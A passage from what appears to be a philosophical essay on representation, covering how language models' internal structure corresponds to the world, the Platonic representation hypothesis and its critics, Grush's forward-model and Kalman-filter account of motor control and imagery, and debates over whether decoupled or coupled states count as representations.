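This explains why neither the colour study nor the map study establishes exploitation. The models' internal arrangement corresponds to the world, but it also corresponds to the statistics of the text, which themselves correspond to the world. Neither a probe nor a ranking of similarities can show which match the model relies on. Gurnee and Tegmark also performed basic interventions on individual neurons that track space or time, and they took these as strong evidence of use. But a neuron can affect the output even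 if the model's success doesn't depend on how well the whole arrangement matches a real map.

### The octopus

Some researchers doubt that a model trained only on text could represent anything beyond text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a story that Williams retells. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is good at noticing patterns taps the cable. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies resemble what the other person would have sent, but it has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that text-only language models are in the same position.

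The octopus story is most convincing if a state can represent coconuts only through causal contact with them. The octopus's states might instead represent coconuts through structural correspondence, if the relations among those states match the relations among coconuts, palm trees and beaches. Williams does not think such a match settles the question, because the octopus might exploit only a match with the patterns in the signals, with the match to the island as a side effect. To decide which match is relevant to the octopus's success, we need to know what its task is.

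Williams uses Shea's account of task functions to settle this by looking at how a model was trained. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Pre-training gives a model only the task of prediction. But people who rate answers can mark false ones down, so Williams argues that models trained on human feedback can have the task of giving true answers. That seems right, but as with SmartCredit, the feedback is only as accurate as the people who give it, and raters who had missed the news would also reward "Warsaw".

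The task alone does not determine which correspondence a model exploits. A model that only predicts text might still use the facts, for instance by working out the true capital and then adjusting the answer to suit a badly informed speaker, while a model with the task of answering truthfully might rely on word statistics. Williams therefore proposes an experiment on cases where the facts and the statistics differ, such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers would alter the model's activations to match either the facts or the statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Performance means predicting probable text for a model that has only had pre-training, and giving correct answers for one trained on human feedback.

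When Williams wrote, nobody had run the full experiment, but researchers had run parts of it. In a study by Merullo and colleagues, a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a language model also turned "China" into "Beijing", which suggests that processing is sensitive to at least some relations between activations. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing success relevance. They moved a model's activation for a city away from the position that matched its real coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that they did not try the rival intervention of moving activations towards or away from positions that matched the word statistics. They also scored answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text. Because the question asked only for a country, the result could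 not show whether the model needed anything more detailed than a grouping of cities by country.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If many different models arrive at the same internal structure, one explanation is that they have all learned the structure of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. As vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind receives pictures and the other receives text.

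Researchers measure agreement between a vision model and a language model by giving the first a set of pictures and the second the matching captions. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each item's ten closest neighbours in each model and counts how many are the same.

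*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise similarity scores. When activations have many dimensions relative to the number of items, even unrelated activations get a positive CKA score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so larger models, which tend to have more layers, have more chances to score well by luck.

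Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the right pictures, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If τ is now a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

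or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, a language model's ability correlated at 0.86 with its CKA score. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between ability and mutual nearest neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They rank measures of agreement from weak to strong and find that the evidence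 for the Platonic claim comes from one of the weakest, although the claim concerns the strongest.

Even the local agreement depends on the test. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from about a thousand pictures to a million, an item's nearest neighbours were much closer to it, and the link between ability and agreement became much weaker. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the link persists in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but vision and language models still agree far less than two models of the same kind. Scale may not be the main cause. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text model with 109 million parameters and a different training objective agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times larger did.

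Landau and Keren deny that such agreement determines what a state represents. They object that Huh and colleagues start with "representation" in the engineering sense and end with a claim about reality that needs the philosophical sense. The evidence fits the more modest conclusion that models trained on large collections of data develop similar useful structures. Landau and Keren also suggest that the chance similarities Gröger and colleagues found are a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, though the two difficulties seem separate. Shuffling the captions can show that a match is not due to luck, but a match that survives could still be with the world, with the habits of people who take and describe photographs, or with both.

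Landau and Keren recommend studying what the shared structure does when a model performs a task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) begins to do this. It uses the Jacobian lens to find, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly converts a language model's vectors into those of a vision model. The researchers then rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to one region of a picture inside a model that handles both pictures and text. That model's descriptions then placed the named object in that region and nowhere else. This is good evidence of causal sensitivity, because it shows that the arrangement learned from text alone can affect how another model describes a picture. To test success relevance as well, researchers would have to distort the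 arrangement by degrees and check whether the model's descriptions of real pictures get worse as the arrangement matches the world less closely.

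## How a forward model works

A forward model takes the current state of a body and a command, and predicts the state or sensations that the command should bring about. Engineers use such models to control machines. In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) proposed that brains use these models, which he calls emulators, to move, perceive and imagine.

### Moving with late feedback

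Control theory separates the controller, which issues commands, from the plant, which is the system it controls. When someone reaches for a cup, the controller consists of motor areas in the brain, and the plant is the arm with its muscles and sensors. The arm turns its current position and a command into a new position. Grush calls this the forward mapping because it follows the direction of cause and effect. The controller must do the opposite and find commands that will take the hand to a desired position. This is the inverse mapping, and a mechanism that performs it is an inverse model.

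A controller can work out the whole sequence of commands in advance (feed-forward control), or it can repeatedly compare the hand's position with the goal and reduce the difference (feedback control). Feedback helps when something unexpected happens, but it arrives late. According to *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on work by Clark and Grush, a reaching movement can't use proprioception (the sense of position from receptors in muscles and joints) for at least 200 to 500 milliseconds. Yet people seem to make corrections in the first 70 milliseconds. Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, concludes that neither simple scheme fits the data. Pure feed-forward control allows no corrections during the movement, and pure feedback control can't make them before feedback arrives.

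The brain sends each command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to a forward model, which predicts the feedback that the movement will produce. The controller can use this prediction until the real feedback arrives. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, list other uses. The brain could subtract the predicted sensations from the actual ones to isolate those it did not cause. It could also work out which change to a command would have corrected a bad outcome, or compare several actions without performing any of them.

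A forward model has to change as the body changes. Limbs grow and muscles weaken, so a command that once moved the hand 2 cm may later move it less. The model therefore needs some way to adjust when its predictions are repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

### Lookup tables and articulated models

For control alone, it does not matter how an emulator makes its predictions. One design is a lookup table, a large memory of past commands and their results. Given a new command, it finds the closest stored command and returns that command's result.

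Grush calls the other design an articulated model. Each important variable of the body has a counterpart inside the model, and the counterparts affect one another as the variables do. In his example, the firing rate of one group of neurons corresponds to the angle of the elbow, and that group excites another whose firing rate corresponds to the arm's angular inertia. The inertia increases with the elbow angle, and the second group's firing rate likewise increases with the first's.

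An articulated model corresponds structurally to the arm because the relations among its parts match those among the arm's parts, and its predictions depend on these relations. A lookup table can give the same predictions for familiar movements even though nothing in it corresponds to the elbow, so good predictions are weak evidence of an articulated model. An unfamiliar condition, such as a weight strapped to the forearm, should be a better test because an articulated model could adjust one part, while a table would need many new entries. Grush assumes that the brain's emulators are closer to articulated models but regards this as an empirical question.

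### The Kalman filter

A forward model's errors can accumulate if nothing corrects them, while sensory signals arrive late and are imprecise. The Kalman filter, an engineering method from around 1960, combines the model's predictions with these signals. At each step it predicts the current state from its last estimate and the command, then moves the prediction part of the way towards what the senses indicate.

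Suppose the filter estimates that the hand is 10 cm from the body, and the next command should move it 2 cm further. The prediction is 12 cm. Proprioception then indicates 13 cm, a difference of 1 cm. The filter applies only a fraction of this difference, called the Kalman gain. With a gain of 0.25, the new estimate is

12 + 0.25 × (13 − 12) = 12.25 cm,

and the next prediction starts from there.

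The filter does not apply the whole difference because some of it may come from noise in the senses. When the senses measure a single quantity directly, the best gain is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the variance of the prediction's error and *R* is the variance of the sensory noise. A gain of 0.25 is right when the senses are three times as noisy as the prediction. Grush compares this to navigating a ship. The crew projects the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and then takes bearings on landmarks. In calm water with poor visibility, they should rely mostly on the projection. With strong, unpredictable currents and clear landmarks, they should rely mostly on the bearings.

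A real arm has many variables, such as joint angles and speeds, so the general version uses lists of numbers. If *x*ₜ is the estimate at time *t* and *x*′ₜ is the prediction, the two steps are

*x*′ₜ = *Vx*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

*x*ₜ = *x*′ₜ + *K*(*S*ₜ − *Ox*′ₜ).

Here *V* describes how the arm's state changes without a command, as when a moving hand keeps moving, and *e*ₜ is the effect of the command. *S*ₜ is the sensory signal, and *O* converts a predicted state into the signal that state should produce. The filter compares the predicted signal with the real one, and *K* converts the difference into a correction to the state.

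With a gain of 1 in the simple example, the estimate would always equal the sensory reading, as in ordinary feedback control. With a gain of 0, the senses would have no effect, and the estimates would run 12, 14, 16 and so on for as long as the commands continued. If the model is slightly wrong, the estimates then drift. Suppose each command really moves the hand only 1.8 cm, and that the senses happen to be perfectly accurate:

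| Commands so far | True position (cm) | Estimate, gain 0 | Estimate, gain 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 12 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 14 | 13.86 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 16 | 15.75 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 18 | 17.61 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 20 | 19.46 |

After five commands, the uncorrected model is off by 1 cm, and its error will keep growing by 0.2 cm per command. With a gain of 0.25, the error is 0.46 cm at that point and later levels off at 0.6 cm, where each correction cancels the new error, so a fixed gain limits the error from a faulty model but doesn't remove it.

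### Judging the hand's position in the dark

Wolpert and colleagues tested whether people combine prediction and sensation in this way. Eight participants each made 300 arm movements. At the start of each trial, the participant saw his arm for two seconds. The light then went out, and he moved his hand slowly to the left or right until he heard a tone. With his other hand, he used a trackball to place a cursor where he thought the thumb of the moved hand was. On some trials, a motor assisted or resisted the movement.

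Participants overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 cm over about the first second, then gradually shrank as movements got longer. The variance of their judgements also rose for a second but then levelled off. A push in the direction of movement increased the average error and resistance reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

The researchers compared three explanations. If the brain used only its motor commands, both the error and the variance would have kept growing. If it used only proprioception, the outside forces should not have changed the error as they did. A Kalman filter that combined a forward model with proprioception reproduced the whole pattern.

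In this explanation, the participant begins with an accurate estimate because he has just seen his arm. The variance *P* is near zero, so the gain is too, and the forward model's errors build up almost uncorrected. As the estimate becomes less certain, the gain rises and proprioception starts to reduce the error. The table's example behaves similarly if the gain stays at 0 for five commands and then changes to 0.25. The error rises to 1 cm, then falls to 0.9, 0.83 and 0.77 as it approaches 0.6.

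Grush explains the early growth in the error slightly differently, saying that proprioceptive feedback is not yet available. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error kept growing for longer than the 200 to 500 milliseconds such feedback takes to arrive.

The model fits the average error less impressively than the variance. Wolpert and colleagues made the forward model exaggerate the effect of force on the hand because participants tended to overestimate distance, and they chose several other settings by trial and error. But the variance rose and levelled off in every simulation they ran. They also predicted, but did not test, that people without proprioception would show steadily growing error and variance, and that people with a damaged forward model would underestimate the distance.

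Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, objects that researchers infer internal models from behaviour, and that a flexible enough model can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The trial-and-error settings give this objection some force, but the experiment did rule out two specific alternatives. It could not show which neurons make the predictions, or whether they form an articulated model.

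### Taking the model off-line

In Grush's account of imagery, the gain is set to zero, so the senses no longer correct the emulator. The command no longer moves the muscles, but its copy still goes to the emulator. The emulator then produces mock versions of the sensations that the movement would have caused, and Grush identifies these with motor imagery, such as imagining the feel of swinging a racket. The estimates 12, 14, 16 could thus describe an imagined reach by a hand that stays at 10 cm.

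A gain of zero is not the best for estimating the hand's actual position, so the brain would have to override its usual gain. The separation from the body is also incomplete. Heart rate and metabolism often rise when people imagine exertion, and their muscles may become slightly active.

A robot called Murphy, which Bartlett Mel described in 1988, shows how a machine can use a forward model off-line. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a video camera that fed a 64 × 64 grid of units, one for each pixel. As the arm moved, each unit learned to predict its next input from the activity of its neighbours and a copy of the motor command. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and camera and run the commands on the grid alone. It tried different routes around obstacles, backing up when the image of the arm hit something, and then moved the real arm along a successful route in one go. The grid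 had no part dedicated to the elbow, since a given pixel might show the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next. It modelled changes in the image of the arm, and so produced visual imagery without a model of the arm itself. Whether this off-line use makes the grid's states representations is a further question.

### Does imagery need an emulator?

The emulation theory and a rival that Grush calls the simulation theory both hold that motor areas are active during motor imagery. According to the simulation theory, imagery is simply this activity while the body stays still. Brain scans show many motor areas active during imagery. Imagined movements also take about as long as real ones, and the limit on how fast people can move a finger between two targets is the same in imagination as in reality. More recently, *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action* reported that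 imagining an earlier reach can help people learn a different movement that follows it. Because both theories include motor activity, none of these findings can be used to choose between them.

Grush's main argument is that commands differ from sensations. A command specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas imagery is something like the feeling of a moving limb. Something has to convert the command into that feeling, and only the body or an emulator can do so. In his analogy, a pilot in a flight simulator sees instruments respond to the controls, but a pilot who moves her hands and feet in an empty room sees no instruments.

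Imagining a "b" turning presumably involves the same command to twist the hand as imagining a "d" turning, but the visual images differ, so the command alone can't determine the image. Commands do seem to contribute, since Mark Wexler and colleagues found that people mentally rotated shapes more successfully while twisting a handle in the same direction than in the opposite one.

This argument is persuasive against the simulation theory as Grush defines it, though he allows that perhaps nobody holds it in that form. It establishes less about the emulator, because a lookup table of remembered sensations would also convert commands into mock sensations. The argument therefore gives no support to articulated models in particular.

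Grush's other case concerns phantom limbs, which people continue to feel after an amputation. Some can move their phantom at will, while for others it seems frozen. The neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran told Grush that in people with frozen phantoms, the limb had commonly been paralysed before the amputation. Grush suggests that during the paralysis, every command produced the same unchanging sensation, and the emulator adjusted to predict no movement. In people who lost a working limb suddenly, the emulator never received evidence that commands had stopped working, because it received no feedback from the limb after the amputation, rather than feedback that nothing had moved. The simulation theory would imply that people with frozen phantoms can't form the motor plan, yet they know exactly which movement they are failing to make.

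The evidence for this explanation is weak. Grush cites only a personal communication for the link with paralysis, and he notes that other cases of paralysis suggest that emulators do not always adapt. Collins, Robinson-Freeman and colleagues interviewed 17 amputees with frozen phantoms for *A Survey of Frozen Phantom Limb Experiences* (2018), and 12 of them had no paralysis before the amputation. Only two of the other five felt the phantom in a position similar to the paralysed limb's. The sample was small, and 15 of the 17 had lost a leg, but the results are evidence against prior paralysis being the usual cause.

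Movable phantoms may not be purely off-line either. *New insights into muscle activity associated with phantom hand movements* (Chateaux, Rossel and colleagues, 2024) reports muscle contractions in the remaining upper arm that differed with the phantom movement performed. It also cites earlier work in which researchers cut off the blood supply to the residual limb to suppress its sensory signals, and the feeling of movement disappeared even though the muscles could still contract. The feeling should have persisted if an emulator produced it from commands alone. Real feedback from the stump therefore seems to play a part, which makes phantom movement a poor example of a model running without the senses. Grush used the phantoms mainly to illustrate how the two theories differ, and his argument about commands and sensations does not depend on them.

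### Recent evidence from brains

Researchers have long suspected that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, contains forward models, but they disagree about how good the evidence is. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a study of monkeys, calls the evidence strong, while Mangalam argues that nobody has found a clear neural implementation after decades of looking.

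*Stage-dependent cerebrocerebellar communication during sensorimotor processing* (Romano, van Driessche and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier electrical recordings as limited and reports new ones from 12 mice as they moved their whiskers. In the 200 milliseconds before a movement, activity in the motor cortex led activity in the cerebellum by about 2.4 milliseconds. Once the movement began, the cerebellum led by about 2.5 milliseconds. The activity of Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, correlated more strongly with activity in the sensory cortex than in the motor cortex.

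We would expect this if the cortex sends the cerebellum a copy of its commands and the cerebellum returns a prediction of how the movement will feel. The timing is better evidence than the correlation, since the cerebellum and the sensory cortex might be active together only because both receive signals from the moving whiskers. Romano and colleagues also used light to alter the activity of relay neurons between the two structures, and the effects agreed with their computer model of the circuit.

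Other parts of the cerebellum work differently. In *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, Mildren and Cullen (2026) tested two regions that many researchers had expected to filter out sensations caused by an animal's own movements. In two monkeys, Purkinje cells there responded just as strongly when the animal moved its head as when a machine moved it. When a restraint held the head still as the monkeys tried to move it, the 60 cells tested showed no detectable response to the motor command. These regions apparently track the head's actual motion without an efference copy. Mildren and Cullen contrast them with the nearby anterior vermis, where recent work does suggest forward models. Calling the whole cerebellum a forward model is therefore too broad, and researchers have to test each region separately.

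*Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation* (Parrell, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the brain makes predictions for movements it cancels. Participants read words aloud while headphones played back their voices with the vowels slightly altered. People compensate for such changes by shifting their next vowels the other way. On some trials the word turned red after 200 milliseconds, a signal to stay silent. Participants then heard an altered recording of the previous trial at about the time they would have spoken.

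Speakers still compensated on later trials, by about a third as much as when they had spoken. They showed no such effect when a cue told them to stay silent before the word appeared, so hearing the altered recording was not enough. They apparently predicted how the word would sound when they prepared to speak, and learned from the mismatch. Parrell and colleagues think the prediction came from the plan to speak, which would mean that a forward model does not always need a copy of a command sent to the muscles. The experiment separates the two steps in Grush's account of imagery, because the speakers withheld the movement but what they heard could still correct the model.

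## Running without outside feedback as a test

Mel's robot, Murphy, planned its reaches with its arm and camera disconnected and moved the real arm only afterward, so the arm's movements could not influence the plan. An internal state is decoupled when it performs its function while the thing it stands for is absent or not affecting it. Some philosophers think that only states that can be decoupled are representations, and that the rest merely respond to the world.

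### Standing in for what is absent

A plant can turn its leaves towards the sun without an internal stand-in for the sun, because the light directly controls how they move, but an animal returning to food it buried last week has no such signal to follow. In a 1991 essay, the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that a system uses representations if it coordinates its behaviour with things that are not always "reliably present" to it by having something else stand in for them. The stand-in must also belong to a general scheme in which related states can stand in for other things.

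Chemero and Eck (1999) point out in *An Exploration of Representational Complexity Via Coupled Oscillator Systems* that Haugeland's remarks took up only two of his essay's 27 pages, and that he called them "dogmatic and sketchy". Later writers still treated them as a definition, and had to work out for themselves what "reliably present" meant.

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, used Haugeland's idea to answer critics of representation. Researchers had recently built or simulated insect-like robots that moved around without internal models, and the critics concluded that cognition in general might not need representations. Clark and Toribio accepted this account of the robots, but objected that a signal from the environment was always available to drive the behaviour. The robots were therefore not evidence about harder problems, which Clark and Toribio called "representation-hungry".

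A problem is representation-hungry if it concerns something absent, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, or something abstract, which for Clark and Toribio means something whose physical signs have little in common. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* gives the example of the pope's belongings. His ring and his robes look nothing alike, so an agent that treats them as a group cannot be responding to a single kind of signal.

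Clark and Toribio's own example of behaviour guided by something absent concerns macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Other monkeys that have seen the grooming avoid fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming has stopped. Something in their brains presumably preserves what they saw. Facchin stresses that Clark and Toribio offered this as a challenge, not a proof. They allowed that someone might one day explain such behaviour without representations, but said nobody had done so yet.

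### The two chessboards

In 1997 Grush proposed a stricter test based on forward models. The lecture slides *Representation 1* explain his distinction between a presentation and a representation. A presentation carries information about its target because the target affects it. A representation is a model of the target that a system uses off-line to try out actions and assess their likely consequences without suffering them.

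Grush illustrates the distinction with two chessboards. One board follows the actual game move by move. On the other, a player tries out possible moves. If the player advances the queen on the second board and loses it three moves later, the queen in the actual game is still safe, and the player has a reason to choose a different move.

The second board may show a position that the actual game never reaches, so it need not carry information about the game's current state. Grush's test therefore differs from the criterion of carrying information. The board stands for the game because of how the player uses it, and Grush connects an emulator to the body in the same way, through its use.

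In 1999 Clark and Grush combined this test with Haugeland's idea in a position they called minimal robust representationalism. They proposed that a creature has "full-blooded" internal representations if and only if it has internal states or processes whose role is to act as "decouplable surrogates" for specifiable things, usually outside the nervous system. Correlation with those things is not enough. They offered the forward models that help control reaching as a clear, minimal case that evolution could plausibly have produced.

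### How decoupled is a forward model?

It is not obvious that a forward model for reaching is decoupled, partly because there are several things it could be decoupled from. *Body Language Representation in Action*, a review of a book by Mark Rowlands, mentions the action, the target of the action and the current context. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, distinguishes weak from strong decoupling. For a forward model, the difference is roughly this. In weak decoupling, the model runs ahead of delayed feedback while the body is moving. In strong decoupling, there is no feedback and no movement. (The speakers who cancelled a word in the experiment by Parrell and colleagues were in between, since they did not speak but still heard a voice that could correct their predictions.)

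An ordinary forward model is only weakly decoupled during a reach. With a Kalman gain of 0.25, each sensory reading removes a quarter of the estimate's error. If the model and the senses are otherwise accurate, a starting error of 1 cm shrinks to about 0.24 cm after five readings. The estimate runs slightly ahead of the feedback, but the hand's earlier positions continually affect it through the senses.

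Chemero and Eck argue that this does not amount to decoupling at all. They identify three situations in which something is not "reliably present". In all three, the target is not constantly causing the internal state, but they differ in other ways:

| Situation | Is the target absent? | Is the system working properly? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty detector fires when nothing is there | Yes | No |
| A forward model predicts the arm's position during a reach | No | Yes |
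| Someone reasons about a thing that is not there | Yes | Yes |

Clark described decoupling as the ability to guide behaviour when the thing represented is absent, and associated it with imagination and off-line reflection. The last row covers that situation. During a reach, however, the arm is still present, and feedback about it is delayed by only a few milliseconds.

Chemero and Eck add that a simple device could replace some forward models. A cat's legs repeat the same cycle as it walks, so a circuit could predict a leg's current signals by replaying those from exactly one cycle earlier. They conclude that an emulator is just a mechanism in constant contact with its target, with a learned time delay.

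They are right about the model's situation during a reach, but the delay circuit is a poor substitute for a forward model because it takes no commands. It would make the same prediction whether the cat was about to take another step or jump. A forward model gives different predictions for different commands, so a system can use it off-line to compare actions before performing them. Clark and Grush's case depends on this use. A forward model that could run only during movement would not meet their test, however well it predicted.

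### From off-line use to representation

The argument that off-line use shows representation can be set out in four steps:

1. While a model runs off-line, its states guide the system's choice of action.
2. During that time, the thing modelled is not acting on those states.
3. The chosen action nevertheless suits the thing modelled, and not by luck.
4. The best explanation is that the states stand for that thing.

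Murphy clearly satisfies the premise about guidance, since the robot moved its arm along whichever route had worked on the grid. The premise is harder to establish for people, because motor imagery might accompany planning without contributing to it. The evidence that off-line place-cell activity causes a rat's choice is also incomplete.

The premise that feedback is absent is also easier to check in a robot, because an engineer can unplug the arm. A person's arm keeps sending signals to the brain during imagery, and experiments on phantom limbs suggest that even signals from a stump can matter.

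Even when the target is absent, something else may supply information about it. Facchin imagines Benedetta, who has never visited Milan and lands at an airport some 60 km from its cathedral. She finds the cathedral by reading signs and metro maps, or by asking people. Facchin argues that environments are usually this helpful. If so, we cannot infer an internal stand-in from the target's absence alone. The premise therefore has to exclude indirect sources of information as well as the target itself. Murphy's camera presumably supplied the obstacles' positions before it was disconnected, but it could not supply the results of movements the arm had not made.

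Researchers can test the premise about fit by damaging the model and seeing whether the choices get worse. If Murphy did equally well with a scrambled grid, the grid's fit would not explain its success.

The last step is the most doubtful. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin describe someone who always has to walk around a sideboard to cross her hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but she takes the same curved path, perhaps because the lights are off. Her behaviour still fits the absent sideboard. If her habit involved no representation while the sideboard was there, removing it cannot have added one.

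A habit repeats a movement that worked in the past. Murphy did more, searching for a route on the grid before it moved. To explain its choice, we need to explain how the grid gave correct results for movements that the arm did not make. We can explain this well by saying that the grid stood for the arm's appearance, but not by appealing to a stored habit.

The sideboard also raises a difficulty for Grush's distinction. Murphy's grid used the same learned connections whether the camera was on or off, yet according to Grush it presented the arm while the camera was on and represented it once the camera was off. *Representation II*, a later set of slides in the same series, suggests instead that presentations may be the building blocks of representations, which are presentations that a system has taken off-line. This would also help explain how the grid's states came to stand for the arm, since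 the camera connected those states with the arm while Murphy was learning.

It therefore seems better to treat successful off-line use as evidence of what a state stands for than as the event that turns it into a representation. Unplugging the camera ruled out the rival explanation that the arm itself was driving the activity of the grid's units, but it didn't change what those units stood for.

### Can a coupled state represent?

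If off-line use is only evidence, a state might represent something even if it can never be used off-line. Clark accepted this in 1997, using the example of a group of neurons in a rat's posterior parietal cortex that carry information about the position of the rat's head. There was no reason to think these neurons could work without a constant stream of signals from the body, but he still found it useful to call them representations. In later work he called such cases weak internal representations, and reserved "strong" for states that a system can use to solve problems off-line.

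Shea (2018) does not require decoupling either. On his theory, a state that depends on current input can be a representation if its relation to the world explains how the system performs its task function.

Clark and Grush's test would exclude many of the states that researchers most often call representations, because those states need not be able to work without their input. BERT computes its activation for "waltzes" from the words in front of it, and an image network's dog-face unit responds to the picture it is given. Chemero and Eck object that, on a definition of this kind, most connectionist networks (an older term for many neural networks) would have no representations. Denying that the mind uses representations would then be much less radical than its supporters intend. *Representation 1* notes another odd result. The controller's specification of its goal presumably would not count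 as a representation, because it is not part of the emulator, although the movement depends on it just as much.

Grush was strict because he wanted a theory that sharply separates cognition from behaviour that is merely complex and adaptive. According to the more liberal account in *Representation II*, any control system needs information about what it controls, so representations are nearly everywhere. That agrees with how neuroscientists talk, but then having representations no longer distinguishes thinking from simple regulation.

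The two accounts partly address different questions. Grush's test may be a good way to tell whether a system can reason with a model. But a coupled state can still be wrong, and its error can explain what the system does. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to one side of an object because their visual system misjudges its position, even though the object affects that system throughout. So if a representation is a state that can be right or wrong, it does not require strong decoupling.

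Representation requires a much weaker kind of independence. Michael Wheeler suggested in 1996 that a representation must, at least once, have caused behaviour suited to something that was absent. Chemero and Eck point out that a system could meet this condition just by occasionally misrepresenting. A state that can falsely indicate a fly must be able to occur when there is no fly. This weaker independence therefore adds almost nothing to the requirement that a representation can be wrong.

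Memory falls between these extremes. In experiments by the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic, an animal saw a signal indicating which way to move but had to wait before moving. Some neurons stayed active during the delay and returned to normal afterward. Because the signal had gone, their activity was standing in for something absent, which makes these neurons a good candidate for Haugeland's stand-ins. They are not a good candidate for Grush's second chessboard, because the animal did not need to use the activity to try out alternatives.

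### Clocks, rhythms and unused simulators

Running without outside feedback is not enough to make an internal state a representation. The hands of a clock in a sealed room keep matching the time of day without any signal from the sun. They would still do so if the clock were inside a robot but connected to nothing. Yet the robot would have no internal representation of the time, because nothing the robot does would depend on the clock.

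Now suppose the engineer connects the clock to the motors so that the robot returns to its charger before dark. If the clock runs slow and the robot is still out at nightfall, we can explain the failure by saying that the clock was wrong about the time. The clock now has a reasonable claim to represent the time because of how the robot uses it, not because it runs without feedback, which it also did before it was connected. It would still fail Grush's test, because it takes no commands and the robot cannot use it to try out actions.

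Chemero and Eck's oscillators show that it also matters what a device does once its input stops. They compare several devices that can synchronise with a beat:

- A simulated neuron of a standard type fires in time with pulses of input, but falls silent as soon as they stop.
- A pendulum continues to swing, but drifts back to its own natural frequency. Its movement soon depends on the pendulum and not on the beat.
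- An adaptive oscillator, which researchers designed to model how people follow a beat, changes its own frequency to match the input. If the beats repeatedly arrive before it expects them, it speeds up, and if they arrive late, it slows down. As its confidence grows, it ignores sounds that fall far from the expected beat.

The pendulum and the adaptive oscillator both keep going without outside feedback, but only the oscillator retains the tempo it has picked up. If another mechanism used the oscillator to time a foot tap, we would have much better reason to say that the oscillator represents the beat than that the pendulum does.

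Rhythm generators in the spinal cord are a harder case. These networks of neurons can produce the alternating pattern of walking without sensory feedback from the legs. Their activity guides action and corresponds to the movement of the legs, but it does so because it causes that movement. Their output is a motor command to the muscles, and nothing has to use it in place of information about where the legs are.

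The generator's timing has to suit the legs, but a useful match is not enough to make it a representation of them. Gładziejewski cites the example of a key, which opens a door only if its shape matches the lock, but nobody would normally say that the key represents the lock.

Clark and Grush described a different mechanism in cats, a midbrain structure that mimics some of the forelimb's dynamics. It gives the cat an estimate of where the limb is now, while signals from the limb still reflect where it was. A copy of the spinal rhythm could acquire a similar role if another circuit used it to predict the position of the legs, so the same firing pattern might be a command in the spinal cord and a representation in that circuit.

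A lookup table can pass the test of off-line use. A robot could look up the stored results of several commands, choose the best, and succeed because the entries were accurate or fail because one was wrong. Each entry seems to represent the result of a command, much as each entry in a rat's list of connected places would represent a connection. But the table as a whole is not a model of the arm, so success off-line with familiar movements does not show that a system has such a model.

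A simulator has the opposite problem if no other part of the system uses its output. It might model every joint of the arm accurately and run for hours without feedback, and a researcher with a probe could read the elbow's angle from it, but its accuracy would explain none of the system's successes. If an engineer built it to guide the arm but forgot to connect it, a theory that derives functions from design might say that it has the function of representing the arm but has never been able to perform it. If the simulator arose by accident, it would not even have that function.

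### Gładziejewski's four conditions

These cases suggest that decoupling should be one condition among several. Gładziejewski proposes four that are jointly sufficient: structural resemblance, action guidance, decouplability and error detection. He does not claim that each is necessary, because he doubts that representation has a strict definition. A mechanism that meets all four counts as a representation because it works enough like an ordinary map, which clearly is one.

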